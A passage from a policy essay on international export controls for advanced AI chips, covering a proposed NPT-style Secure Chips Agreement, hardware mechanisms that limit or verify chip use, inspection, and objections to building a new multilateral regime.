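The hospital in Chengdu that wants chips to read medical scans has almost no way to contest a refusal. The group could let it submit evidence, give it written reasons with the secret parts removed, and ask officials from a second member country to review the decision. This would take staff time that licensing agencies lack, and front companies could use the reasons to write better applications. These steps also wouldn't help the hospital much if it could only promise to use the chips for medical scans and couldn't prove it.

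Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely on checks instead. It follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. A country that wanted large numbers of advanced chips would have to regulate its AI developers and track its chips, and an international agency would help monitor whether it did. Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

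- Suppliers give each chip a unique number and record transfers in a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
- The last recorded holder becomes responsible for a missing chip, and inspectors carry out random audits.
- New chips include security features that can check or limit their use.
- Suppliers withhold large quantities of chips from countries that don't meet the agency's safeguards.

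The agreement would do less for China than it appears to. Belfield expects the agency to consist of US allies at first, which would leave China without a practical way to qualify. Moreover, the commitments concern safe AI development, while the original American rules aimed to slow China's military. A country could test its models carefully and still use them to design missiles. Conditional access better suits countries such as Malaysia or Saudi Arabia, where the main worries are diversion and unsafe development.

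#### What a chip could check

Security features could let suppliers set conditions for a single buyer rather than a whole country. One such feature would limit how fast data can leave a group of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but a very slow connection to anything else. The chips could run a finished model and send out its answers, but they would be almost useless as part of a larger training run.

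Chips training a model together have to keep exchanging corrections to it. If the model has 70 billion adjustable numbers, stored at two bytes each, one full exchange is 140 gigabytes. Over a link of 10 megabytes per second, that would take almost four hours, and 10,000 exchanges would take more than four years. The same link could carry a great deal of text. The hospital could therefore use its chips without adding much to China's capacity to train large models. The limit would not stop an army from running a finished model on the same chips.

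Other features would control use more directly. A chip could be designed to stop working unless it regularly received a signed permission, or to start a large training run only after several governments had approved the run. The Chip Security Act would require only a way to detect diversion.

Scher and Thiergart say the vast majority of the methods they studied would need years of research before anyone could use them. A location check fails if an attacker extracts the chip's secret key. The limit on outgoing data would also weaken if developers found ways to train models while exchanging data less often or in smaller amounts. These features also wouldn't affect the chips China already has that lack them.

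Buyers would have to trust the chips too. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, and a chip that foreign governments could switch off would worry Beijing much more. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest either an open design that both sides could inspect or a security processor from each side, with both having to agree before the chip works. They estimate that doubling the parts might raise the cost of the security features from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

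Even a trusted design could go wrong in the factory. Aarne and Petrie would thoroughly test one finished device in every 1,000, chosen at random. The chance of catching at least one tampered device is:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.999^(number of tampered devices)

The chance of detection is 63% for 1,000 tampered devices but under 10% for 100. A secret training centre with thousands of altered chips is therefore much easier to catch than a thief, who might need only one altered chip to steal a model.

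Physical inspection can replace many of these features now. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to show whether any leave. India accepted much closer supervision of its Cray supercomputer in the 1980s. China is less likely to admit foreign inspectors, especially since it can already rent chips abroad without accepting inspections.

### Objections to a new regime

A formal regime would probably take years to build. CSIS's *Meeting the Technology Transfer Challenge* predicted a "long slog" in 2022, and Belfield notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency took 13 years to agree on its model for inspections. Wolf lists the objections he hears most often, including that officials are already overworked, that governments have no shared view of which technologies to cover, and that agreement on general principles soon fades. He considers these concerns valid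 but thinks the allies can overcome them.

Some critics would rather not build a regime. Export Compliance Daily's *Wassenaar Can't Adapt to Modern Export Control Concerns, Former NSC Official Says* (2022) reports former official Tobin's view that the United States should work with small sets of countries, one technology at a time. The American licence exception for countries with equivalent controls already works this way. By late 2024, 11 countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies it covered. The exception needs no secretariat or treaty, but the US government alone decides which countries' controls are good enough.

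Industry could also use a regime for its own ends. William Reinsch, who wrote the 2022 CSIS commentary, says CoCom countries often wanted to control a technology only once they dominated the market for it. Wolf and Weinstein would forbid controls that merely protect trade, though they admit these are hard to tell apart from other controls.

Just Security's proposal would also limit China's production of older chips for cars and refrigerators, partly because China is about to become the largest producer. It lists as a benefit that companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would no longer compete with Chinese companies for ASML's DUV machines. Those companies would therefore have a commercial reason to support the controls, whether or not the machines posed any danger. Officials need companies' advice to write good technical rules, but they could publish that advice and keep companies from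 choosing or paying the evaluators.

The objection about blocs is harder to answer with a rule. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, expected a new regime to have less support and weaker restrictions than CoCom, for much the same reasons as Lind and Mastanduno. Wolf adds that Beijing could present the regime to other countries as an elite club hoarding technology, and the recent UN votes suggest that many would be receptive.

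In April 2026 China also gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign rules that it considers improperly extraterritorial. Just Security argues that allies could avoid this conflict by writing matching controls into their own laws. But China blocked Nexperia's exports after the Dutch government acted under Dutch law, so national laws may offer little protection.

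Members could adopt the more modest rules without founding a new organization. They could exchange notices of refusals, publish a list and report to their parliaments, though some would first have to change their confidentiality rules. The EU may be open to this. According to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič offered closer coordination with the United States "on an equal footing" on 30 November, while Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position against the MATCH Act.
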